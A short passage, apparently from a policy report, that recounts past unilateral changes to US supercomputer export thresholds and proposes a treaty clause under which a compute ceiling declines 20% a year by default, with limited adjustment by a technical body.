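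A government that can't get agreement may act alone. In 1993 the United States raised the supercomputer threshold it shared with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. In 2002 the United States raised its own threshold without the consensus of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that coordinates such controls. State Department officials told GAO that this could make later agreements harder to reach.

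The best arrangement is probably a formula that applies by default, with a technical body that can adjust the result within narrow limits. The model clause could lower its ceiling by 20% a year, which would offset algorithmic progress of 25% a year. The 20% rate is illustrative, like the clause's other numbers. The ceiling would fall from 158.4 million TPP to about 81 million after three years. The technical body could change any year's cut by up to ten percentage points if it published its reasons, and larger changes would need a vote of the legislature or the treaty's members. Because the cuts would happen by default, operators who wanted to keep a higher limit would have to produce evidence for it, and delaying a decision would not help them.
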